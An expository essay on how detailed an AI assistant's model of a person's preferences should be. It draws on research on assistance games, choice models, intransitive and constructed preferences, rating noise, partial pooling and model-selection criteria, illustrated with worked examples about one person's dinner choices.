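# How detailed an AI assistant's model of a person's preferences should be

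## What does it mean to model preferences coarsely or finely?

An AI assistant chooses or recommends actions on someone's behalf, whether it is ranking films, answering a medical question or ordering groceries. To do this well, it needs a model of what the person wants. These models differ in resolution, which is how many distinctions they draw between outcomes, people, contexts and degrees of liking. A coarse model of a woman's taste in food might include only the general rule that people prefer cheap meals to expensive ones. A fine model might specify that she wants fish on Fridays, except when her brother visits, and that she chooses badly when she is hungry.

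### The assistance problem

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) models a person and an assistant as players in an assistance game. Both act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but at the start only the person knows the reward function. This function gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Economists call it a utility function. The assistant has to act before it knows the function, and learns about it from what the person does.

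To set up an assistance game, a designer has to decide which reward functions the person might have. That list limits how finely the assistant can distinguish preferences, because the assistant can never learn that the person wants something missing from it, however long it watches. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes a finite list of N possible preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. In their own game, the assistant helps a player build a house in a world modelled on Minecraft, and the player may have any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> houses in mind.

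Suppose an assistant plans dinners for Ruth. It describes each dinner by attributes (also called features), which are properties that a preference model can assign value to, such as price or spiciness. The simplest reward function over attributes is a weighted sum. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this form. If Ruth's weight is 2 on spiciness and −1 on price, a dinner with spiciness 3 and price 4 scores 2 × 3 − 4 = 2.

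The assistant can learn those weights in several ways. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, such as what Ruth cooks when nobody helps her. Preference elicitation means asking her. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sequence of decisions in which the assistant, at each turn, either asks about one more attribute or stops and answers. A reward model is trained to estimate a reward function from people's choices or ratings, and developers use such models to fine-tune chatbots. A recommender system picks the few items a user will probably want from a large pool. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (Huang, Doğan and Gunes, 2026) describes a recommender's usual task as filling in the blanks of a huge table, with a row for each user, a column for each item, and ratings in only a few cells.

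### From choices back to rewards

All of these methods need some assumption about how wanting leads to choosing. If Ruth always took the best dinner on offer, a single slip would refute the truth about her. Most researchers therefore assume noisily rational choice: better options are chosen more often, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* from a set *C* as

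$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. (Milli and colleagues divide by β where others multiply, so in their notation a high value means an erratic person.) With only two options the formula shrinks to what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

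$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)])}$$

Suppose lentil curry is worth 3 to Ruth, fish pie is worth 2, and β = 1. She then picks the curry with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) ≈ 0.73, or on about 73 evenings in 100.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option, and adding as few other assumptions as possible (formally, by maximizing entropy). A wider margin gives a lower β. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, grants that the formula misses much of how people decide, but thinks it succeeds because it reflects the fact that people err more when two options are close in value. Freedman says it is now the dominant model in the safety fine-tuning of large language models.

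With Bayes' rule, the assistant can use the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose it thinks Ruth is equally likely to rate curry one point above fish pie or one point below. If she picks the curry, the probability that she prefers it rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second such choice raises it to 0.88. Each choice between two dinners provides at most one bit of information, so it matters how many unknown quantities the model contains.

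β and the rewards enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell from Ruth's choices alone whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares little and chooses carefully. Modellers usually settle this by assumption. Freedman, for example, sets β to 1 during training.

### Where a model can be coarse or fine

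Preference models differ first in how finely they describe outcomes. A model that scores each attribute separately and adds up the scores assumes that Ruth's liking for red wine does not depend on the food. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) describe a dinner where this assumption fails, because the diner wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. No fixed score for red wine can represent that, since red would have to score both above and below white. One remedy is to score combinations of attributes. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) works with a family of models ranging from one term per attribute to a "flat" model, which stores a separate value for every complete outcome.

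The model can also be coarse or fine about whose preferences it covers. Huang and colleagues distinguish global, group and individual levels, and the group level can itself be coarser or finer. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) sorts users into K clusters. A small K puts unlike people in the same cluster, while a large K leaves too few people in each cluster to learn from. Performance peaked at K = 10 on the two tasks examined. Freedman describes a level between group and individual, in which everyone shares a small set of reward functions and people differ only in how much weight they give each one.

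A still finer model describes what a person prefers in a particular context. Li and colleagues imagine a woman who wants technical terms while she revises for a medical exam and plain words when she is the patient. They therefore define a separate preference profile for each task, which lists the relevant attributes and gives each a preferred value and a weight. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction between someone idly exploring a topic and the same person facing a critical decision. Context can also make a stable preference irrelevant. *PairPref* (2026), a test for assistants that remember their users, keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case but not the other. Ruth's assistant would fail this test if it applied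 her love of chilli to a toddler's birthday tea.

A model can also record how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Ruth may say that she prefers red wine to white, or she may rate red 0.7 and white 0.4. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), which uses these numbers, notes that the simple comparison comes more naturally to people but carries less information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people how much they would pay for the better of two options, which shows the size of the preference as well as its direction. But finer grading does not always help. In the simulations of *When Less Is More* (2025), a method that counts wins recovered the true ranking better from better-or-worse answers than from graded ones, and the advantage grew as the answers got noisier.

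Finally, a model can include more or less of the person's reasoning. The crudest models assume that Ruth never makes mistakes. A model with a single β allows for mistakes but assumes she is equally prone to them in everything she does. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the context, so choices that probably reflect a bias count for less. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of fine-tuning a language model on people's comparisons.) A more detailed model can include a planner, the part of a person that turns what they want into what they do, along with the mistakes it makes.

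A model can be fine in one of these respects and coarse in another, so its size is a poor guide to its resolution. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled ratings may have billions of parameters and tell apart two replies that differ by a word, yet draw no distinction between the raters. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2011) describes a restaurant adviser that keeps a separate but small model for each user. The paper's sample user gives cuisine a weight of 0.4, price 0.2 and parking 0.1. Each option within an attribute also has a probability, such as 0.35 for Italian food, 0.3 for the second-cheapest price band and 0.5 for valet parking. An Italian restaurant with that price and parking earns 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 from these three attributes. The adviser then multiplies a restaurant's total by the share of past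 offers of that restaurant that the user accepted.

### Ruth's dinners at three resolutions

In this example, Ruth's assistant describes a dinner by cuisine (six options), price band (five), main ingredient (meat, fish or vegetables), spiciness (four levels) and drink (red wine, white wine or water). That gives 6 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,080 possible dinners. β is 1 throughout.

| Resolution | What the model contains | Quantities to learn |
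|---|---|---|
| Coarse | One weight each for price, spiciness and meat, the same for everyone in Ruth's city | 3 |
| Middling | Ruth's own value for each option of each attribute, plus the way her choice of drink depends on the main ingredient | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| Fine | Ruth's value for each complete dinner in each of four contexts (alone, with family, with guests, after a late shift), plus the pull of whichever dinner comes first on the list | 4 × 1,079 + 1 = 4,317 |

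Only differences in reward affect choice, so the reward for one option under each attribute can be set to zero. The middling model therefore needs 16 values for its 21 options. The link between drink and main ingredient adds (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 more values. In the fine model, the reward for one dinner in each context can be set to zero for the same reason.

With the coarse model, Ruth gets the same dinner as her neighbour. The middling model can pair white wine with her fish, but it can't represent that she likes Chinese food hot and Italian food mild. The fine model can represent that and any other pattern in the five attributes, but it needs much more data. At one dinner a night, the assistant would need almost twelve years to serve each dinner once in each context. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains that the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number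 of attributes, so valuing each outcome separately is infeasible in most applications. If the attributes contribute independently, an assistant can instead ask about one attribute at a time, which is why the additive assumption is so popular.

### Why something always drops out

Even a very good assistant can't escape the choice by modelling everything, because it evaluates only a description of a dinner. Write φ(*x*) for the description of dinner *x*. If φ(*x*) = φ(*y*), then every reward function over descriptions gives *x* and *y* the same number, even if Ruth likes one and hates the other. For example, two fish dinners can agree on all five attributes while one of them is full of coriander, which she hates. The designer can add coriander as a yes-or-no attribute, but that doubles the number of possible dinners from 1,080 to 2,160. Adding ten such attributes would raise it from 1,080 to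 more than 1.1 million, and the model would still leave out who cooked the dinner and whether Ruth had the same thing last night.

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) notes that a description of a state could in principle go down to the atoms, but nobody could observe such a state, and it would be of no use. The paper also calls it unrealistic to list in advance every feature that may matter to a person. Feeding a neural network raw observations avoids the list, but the network then needs a vast and varied set of human data to learn which details to ignore. The designer therefore still chooses a level of detail, but through the training data instead of a list of features.

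Bobu and colleagues want a description that captures everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant. They turn this into a score that penalises a description for failing to reconstruct the person's own way of seeing the task and for each dimension it uses. The designer chooses a factor, λ, that sets the relative weight of the two penalties. Thompson and colleagues made the same kind of decision by hand. They recognised that diners care about combinations (a restaurant in San Francisco, but only with valet parking) and about variety, but left both out of the system they built.

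Ruth herself expresses her preferences at different levels of detail. She tells a colleague that she likes Italian food, and an hour later sends back a plate of pasta because of the capers. Is there one correct model of what she wants, either in the table or of the same kind, that the others approximate?

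## How finely do people's own preferences distinguish between options?

A model of Ruth's tastes can be correct in every detail only if her tastes are that detailed. The fine model in the table gives every dinner in every context its own number. If Ruth can't tell two dinners apart, or if her answer depends on how the assistant asks, some of those numbers don't match any preference she has.

### Differences too small to notice

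Utility theory usually assumes that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone who is indifferent between *x* and *y*, and between *y* and *z*, is also indifferent between *x* and *z*. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected this assumption with an example about someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. This person is offered 401 cups, ranging from one cube's worth of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. They are indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefer the first cup to the last.

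Luce worked out the rules that such preferences obey. They amount to a utility function plus a just noticeable difference, which is the smallest change in utility that the person can detect. Order theorists call the resulting structure a semiorder. In the simplest case the threshold δ is the same everywhere:

$$x \succ y \iff u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

If the drinker notices only differences of more than 20 steps, at most 20 of the 401 cups can all differ noticeably from one another. A model that ranks all 401 draws many more distinctions than the drinker can taste, but it can still be right, because a comparison with a third cup can separate two neighbours that taste the same. For example, the drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 21 but is indifferent between cup 1 and cup 21. Separating cup 0 from cup 1 gains the assistant little, since the drinker won't notice getting one instead of the other.

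The noisily rational formula has no threshold, but it also implies that very small differences in value barely affect choices. If β = 1 and two dinners differ in value by 0.01, Ruth picks the better one with probability 0.5025. The assistant would need to watch about 160,000 such choices before she had picked the better dinner at a rate two standard errors above 50%.

### Choices that go in circles

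Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for a more serious problem, strict preferences that run in a circle. The main experiment used five gambles, *a* to *e*, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between *a* and *e* and take the better chance.

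Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a screening session. The eight whose choices leaned the expected way returned once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight had circular, or intransitive, preferences. One student preferred *a* to *b* 75% of the time, *b* to *c* 85%, *c* to *d* 80% and *d* to *e* 85%, but preferred *e* to *a* 85% of the time. In a second experiment, 15 students chose between fictional college applicants. None of them realised that their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it.

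A sensible rule can produce such circles. Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates score within three IQ points of each other, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. No reward function can reproduce a circle, because *r*(*a*) would have to be greater than *r*(*b*), and so on down to *r*(*e*), which would have to be greater than *r*(*a*). Adding attributes doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from giving each option a single number, as all three models of Ruth's dinners do.

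In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that a person's choices can form a cycle even when their preferences never do. They imagine a dissertation adviser who meets a student three days a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesdays her order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Her preferences are consistent on any given day, but over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three.

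If a person always has some orderly ranking, even a changing one, then the choice probabilities for any three options must satisfy

$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1$$

Six of Tversky's eight students broke this rule, but Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one did so by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, and again one student broke the rule by more than chance could explain. Their test could have missed some real violations, since it caught 77% of them in simulations, but truly circular preferences seem much rarer than Tversky's results suggest.

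The adviser's case also shows that what looks like noise in a person's choices can be a preference that the model is too coarse to represent. A model that leaves out the day of the week can predict at most two in three of her choices, while one that includes it can predict all of them.

### Answers made up on the spot

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. The paper begins with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks research on choice best fits the third umpire's view.

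Much of this research concerns preference reversals. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 times in 12) | 24 chips (once in 12) | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips (twice in 12) | 5 chips (10 times in 12) | +9 chips |

Players chose the safer bet and the long shot about equally often. But when they were asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. An assistant would rank the safer bet first if it learned from this last group's choices, but the long shot first if it learned from their prices.

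Slovic attributes preference reversals to the way people set prices. They start from the amount they could win, because both are sums of money, and then adjust too little for the odds. When researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This is a problem for methods like the one in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, which measures the strength of a preference by asking people what they would pay, because asking for a price may change which option they appear to prefer.

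Economists tried hard to eliminate the preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, but still found reversals. Later researchers eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently form consistent preferences when inconsistency costs them money, but few people face such penalties when choosing dinner.

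Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is more like architecture than archaeology, and propose a "building code" of guidelines for asking good questions. On this view, if an assistant asks Ruth how much extra she would pay for a spicier dinner, it may be helping to create the number it records. However, the casino bets were a hard case because they were equally good on average. They are weaker evidence about choices in which one option is clearly better for the person.

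### The noise ceiling

People may rate the same item differently on different occasions, which is a practical problem for recommender systems. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this noise in users' ratings in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. The noise creates what researchers call the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study by Said and colleagues of users in a commercial film-recommendation community, defines it as the lowest error we can expect from any recommendation algorithm.

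Suppose Ruth rates a set of films twice and her two ratings typically differ by 0.8 stars (root mean square). If each rating is a stable opinion plus an independent error, the difference contains two errors, so the typical size of one is 0.8 / √2 ≈ 0.57 stars. No recommender can predict her ratings with a smaller typical error than that, however finely it models her.

For choices between two options, the equivalent limit is the noise ceiling: the best accuracy any model could reach, given how often the person contradicts their own earlier answers. Suppose Ruth compares many pairs of dinners twice and gives the same answer 82% of the time. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other, she repeats herself when both answers are right or both are wrong:

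$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.82 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2 \times 0.82 - 1}}{2} = 0.10$$

Even a perfect model of what Ruth wants would therefore match only 90% of her answers, so we should judge a model against 90%.

This calculation assumes she is equally likely to err on every pair. Suppose instead that she always answers 64% of the questions the same way and picks at random on the other 36%. She still repeats herself 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%), but no model can predict her answers with more than 82% accuracy. If her error rate varies between pairs in some other way, the ceiling lies between 82% and 90%. The calculation also assumes she doesn't remember her first answers. If she does, she will repeat some of her mistakes, and the ceiling will look higher than it is.

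### Misjudging one's own reasons

An assistant could ask Ruth what matters to her instead of relying on her noisy choices, but people can be wrong about that too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of imaginary emails to 50 people who handle email at work, and asked which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Each participant made 15 choices, for a total of 750, and then ranked the four factors.

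The participants ranked urgency first, narrowly ahead of effort. In their choices, however, only effort had a statistically significant effect, and urgency had no effect on average. A rule that weighted the factors by the participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly fewer than a rule with equal weights (58.9%). A rule with weights derived from the choices predicted 61.3%, but it was tested on those same choices. The average may also hide differences between people, since urgency would show no effect if it attracted some people to AI help and put others off.

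Lai and colleagues also tested whether a finer model would predict better. They trained four types of machine-learning model on the four factors, then again with all six pairwise interactions added, such as effort mattering more when the sender is important. The interactions did not improve average accuracy, which was 59.7% without them and 59.5% with them. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 55.2%. With 750 choices, each accuracy figure has a standard error of almost two percentage points, so the interactions may be real but too weak to detect with this much data.

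### When finer rating scales help

If people's answers are noisy, a finer rating scale might only record more noise. In *How many bits per rating?*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) say that people answer coarse scales, such as thumbs up or down, faster, but that those ratings give recommenders less to predict with. They compare scales by how much information about preferences each yields per second.

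If Ruth errs 10% of the time and her two answers are equally common, a yes-or-no answer carries 0.53 bits of information out of a possible one. Suppose she needs three seconds for a yes-or-no answer and five for a star rating. The star rating is then worth the extra time only if it carries more than 0.89 bits. A five-star scale could carry up to 2.3 bits, so it could lose more than half of that to noise and still be worth the extra time.

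The benefit also depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They split the group roughly in half and tried to predict how one half had answered from the answers of a few people in the other. One method essentially averaged the answers. The other used a neural network that could learn, for instance, that one person is a harsh rater.

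When Kagrecha and colleagues reduced every answer to positive or negative, the two methods needed almost the same number of people. On a five-point scale the network matched the average with 44% fewer people, and on the full scale with 54% fewer. They point out that developers of language models often collect ratings on several points and then reduce them to "better" or "worse" for training, which loses this advantage. But their experiment tested predictions about a group, and they made the coarse answers by merging fine ones, so it doesn't show whether people answer a simpler question more reliably.

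Feedback can also be finer by covering more attributes. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. A coarse reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Finer models first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as how distorted the image was or whether it showed the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into a predicted rating. The finer models predicted people's ratings less well, perhaps partly because an AI system had supplied the attribute scores.

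When new raters compared images favoured by the coarse model with images favoured by a fine one, they chose each about a quarter of the time and were unsure the other half of the time. When asked which image was funnier, they were unsure 98.6% of the time. Collins and colleagues then built an artificial target from three known attributes. A model that learned those three did better than the coarse model. Adding more attributes helped little, and a model given only the wrong attributes did much worse. So detail helps if the designer already knows which details matter, but designers often don't know this.

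### Noise or vagueness?

Ruth's answers could be this noisy even if she knows exactly what she likes, because she may sometimes answer carelessly. If she errs independently 10% of the time, the majority of three answers to the same question is right 97% of the time, so an assistant can recover a sharp preference from unreliable answers. *Rate it again*, a 2009 paper by Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, used repeated ratings to reduce the noise in users' data and made recommendations more accurate. That would be hard to explain if the users had no stable tastes.

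Asking Ruth each question twice can't show whether she sometimes slips or sometimes has no preference. She would repeat 82% of her answers if she had a preference on every pair but slipped one time in ten, and also if she had no preference on 36% of pairs and answered only those at random. The assistant could tell the two cases apart by asking each question four times. She would split her answers two against two on about 5% of the questions in the first case and 13.5% in the second.

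Asking repeatedly doesn't help when the answer depends on the form of the question. Nearly all the casino players' reversals ran in the same direction, so they weren't random mistakes. If the experimenters had collected more choices and prices, they would probably have become more certain of two conflicting rankings. Ruth's hatred of coriander will probably show up however the assistant asks. But if she chooses one of two similar curries and puts a higher price on the other, there is no single ranking for a finer model to capture, and its designer has to decide which kind of answer should count.

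## How can simplicity be weighed against predictive accuracy?

Even when Ruth has a clear preference, her assistant has to infer it from a limited number of noisy answers. A coarse model gets some of her tastes wrong however much data it has, because it can't represent them. A fine model can represent them, but may fit the noise in her answers as if it were taste. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance.

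### When a personal estimate beats a group average

Suppose the assistant estimates how much Ruth likes spicy food from a sample of her answers. If it could repeat the exercise with fresh samples, it would get a slightly different estimate each time. Bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and the truth, and variance is how widely they scatter around their own average. If the assistant then predicts her next answer, its errors add up as follows:

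$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise in the answer} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

No model can remove the noise, so the choice of resolution affects only the other two terms.

Let *t*² be the variance in true liking between people, and *s*² the variance of one person's answers around their true liking. The assistant already knows the city's average liking from thousands of other diners. If it uses that average for everyone, its squared error is *t*² on average, by the definition of *t*². This error is all bias, so more answers from Ruth don't reduce it. If the assistant instead averages *n* answers from Ruth, the error is all variance and equals *s*²/*n*. Her personal average is therefore more accurate when

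$$\frac{s^2}{n} < t^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \frac{s^2}{t^2}$$

With *s*² = 1 and *t*² = 0.25, the threshold is four answers. Modelling people individually is worthwhile almost immediately if they differ a lot and answer consistently. It may never be worthwhile if they are very similar and answer erratically.

The threshold applies to each quantity in the model. If each answer gives information about only one quantity, the middling model of Ruth's dinners needs 80 answers to reach the threshold for all 20 of its quantities. The fine model has 4,317 quantities, so it needs 17,268 answers, or about 47 years of dinners.

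### Partial pooling

The assistant doesn't have to choose between the two averages. Partial pooling estimates Ruth's liking as a weighted mix, with weight *w* on her own average and 1 − *w* on the group's. Her answering errors are unrelated to how she differs from other people, so the expected squared error of the mix is

$$w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\,t^2$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n} = \frac{n}{n + s^2/t^2}$$

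In the example this is *n*/(*n* + 4), so the group average counts for as much as four of Ruth's own answers.

| Answers from Ruth | Weight on her own average | Error of group average | Error of personal average | Error of partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row. It gives the more detailed estimate more weight as data accumulates, so the assistant doesn't have to choose a single level of detail. It works for contexts as well as people. For example, the assistant can estimate Ruth's taste on Fridays by combining her Friday answers with her answers on other days. If her Fridays are much like the rest of her week, *t*² is close to zero and the day has almost no effect on the estimate, so no one has to remove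 it from the model.

The designer can estimate *t*² from the data. If people's averages over two answers have a variance of 0.75, and noise accounts for *s*²/2 = 0.5 of it, the remaining 0.25 is real difference between people. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this method to 1,394 people who scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. People use such scales differently, so Raj estimated a baseline and a stretch factor for each rater. The typical error in predicting new scores was 25.52 points with one setting for everyone, 23.73 with settings fitted to each rater alone, and 23.33 with partial pooling. Most of the improvement came from modelling individuals, but partial pooling still predicted better than the purely individual fit for 77% of raters.

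Partial pooling predicts best on average, but it can make predictions worse for unusual people. In the example, if likings follow a bell curve, about one person in 20 is so far from the group average that their own two answers alone would predict their likings better than the mix. Liu and Zhang (2026) report this kind of distortion in models of yogurt purchases in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*. They compared the standard partial-pooling method in marketing with a neural network that other researchers had trained on many artificial prediction tasks. The network predicted purchases better, and its lead was largest for shoppers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases.

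Reward models can use the same principle. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives each user the population's weights plus a personal deviation. It penalises large weights, so a user's weights move far from the population's only with a fair amount of data from that user.

### Counting the bits

Partial pooling determines how much to trust a distinction already in the model. A designer can decide whether to include a distinction at all by treating the model as a way of compressing data. This idea is called the minimum description length principle, and Cueva (2026) applies it to models of economic choice in *Theory as Data Compression*.

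Imagine that the assistant has to send a record of people's choices to another device in as few bits as possible. A choice to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so it takes one bit if *p* is 1/2 and three bits if *p* is 1/8. A model that predicts well therefore shortens the record. But the other device also needs the model's parameters to decode it, and a finer model has more of them. With *N* observations, the data determine each parameter only to within about 1/√*N*, so stating it takes roughly ½ log₂ *N* bits. The best model is the one with the shortest total. (The same subtraction, predictive bits gained minus bits of complexity, can serve as a test of whether it is useful to credit someone with a preference at all.)

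The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is this rough total on a different scale. For a model with *k* parameters and maximum likelihood *L*,

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k\ln N$$

and lower is better. Suppose 400 diners each choose between a spicy dish and a mild one. The designer can treat them as one group, split them into younger and older diners, or split them again by the side of the river they live on. Each group needs one parameter, its probability of choosing the spicy dish.

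| Groups | Spicy choices | Bits for choices | Bits for parameters | Total bits | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 of 400 | 400.0 | 4.3 | 404.3 | 560.5 |
| 2 | 120 and 80 of 200 | 388.4 | 8.6 | 397.0 | 550.4 |
| 4 | 63, 57, 43 and 37 of 100 | 387.3 | 17.3 | 404.6 | 560.9 |

The split by age saves 11.6 bits and adds 4.3, so it is worth making. The split by riverbank saves only 1.1 bits and adds 8.6, so it is not. With 8,000 diners and the same percentages, the riverbank split would save 21.7 bits and add 13, and four groups would be the better model. More data can therefore justify a more detailed description of the same tastes.

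The designer in this example knows who belongs to which group. If an algorithm has to discover the groups, the designer can still use BIC to choose how many there should be. *Describing complex disease progression using joint latent class models* (2022) notes that BIC has repeatedly identified the right number in tests, but that it mainly rewards fit and can lead to groups that are hard to tell apart.

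Counting parameters is a crude way to measure complexity, since two models with the same number can differ greatly in how many patterns they can fit. Cueva compares two theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In expected utility theory, people are cautious because an extra pound matters less the richer they are, while in dual theory they are cautious because they distort probabilities. When Cueva simulated people who followed expected utility, BIC identified the right theory only 48% of the time, because dual theory was flexible enough to fit the noise. A fuller measure of description length, which penalises a model for the range of data it could have fitted, identified the right theory 99% of the time.

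The choice of criterion also affects which model is selected for real people. Cueva reanalysed the answers of 179 students in Zurich, each of whom had valued 50 gambles, and selected a model for each student. Description length most often selected a one-parameter model (86 students), and BIC most often selected a two-parameter model (70 students). Cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, most often selected a four-parameter model (78 students).

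Nobody knows which of these models is true of the students, and an assistant may not need the true one. In some of Cueva's simulations, cross-validation often picked the wrong theory because the data barely constrained the right theory's parameter, and the wrong theory gave steadier predictions. That is a failure if the goal is to understand Ruth, but if an assistant only has to predict her next choice, a little bias may be worth accepting in exchange for much less variance.

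### How much is left to explain?

None of these criteria shows how much better a model could get. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model's error with that of a naive rule and with the lowest error achievable from the same information:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

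Fudenberg and colleagues used the same Zurich data, in which students had stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as each gamble. The naive rule predicted that each answer would equal the gamble's average payout, and its squared error was 103.81. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they built a lookup table that predicted the average answer to each gamble, and its error was 65.58. Expected utility theory had an error of 99.67, which makes it 11% complete. Prospect theory, in which people weigh probabilities unevenly and treat gains and losses separately, had an error of 67.38 and was 95% complete.

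Both the theory and the lookup table made one prediction for everybody, so neither accounted for differences between students. When the researchers sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the lookup table's error fell to 55.45. That figure comes from a smaller test sample with a standard error of about 6, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a more detailed account of the gambles could have reduced the error by less than 2 points, while even a crude grouping of people seems to have reduced it by about 10. Completeness can thus help a designer decide where to add detail.

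It can also show how well a coarse description predicts. In another test, people made up sequences of eight coin tosses, and the task was to predict the last toss from the first seven. A full lookup table needs 128 rows, one for each possible sequence of seven. A table with eight rows, one for each possible number of heads in the first seven tosses, achieved 59% of the full table's improvement over guessing.

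A high completeness score may simply mean that a model could fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore tested models on randomly generated valuations of 25 gambles. The valuations had to follow only basic rules, such as valuing a better gamble at least as highly as a worse one. A model's restrictiveness is its error on such data divided by the naive rule's error, averaged over many random data sets. A model that fits every data set perfectly scores 0.

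| Model of risky choice | Free parameters | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, money curve and one probability parameter | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Prospect theory, two probability parameters | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, all three | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

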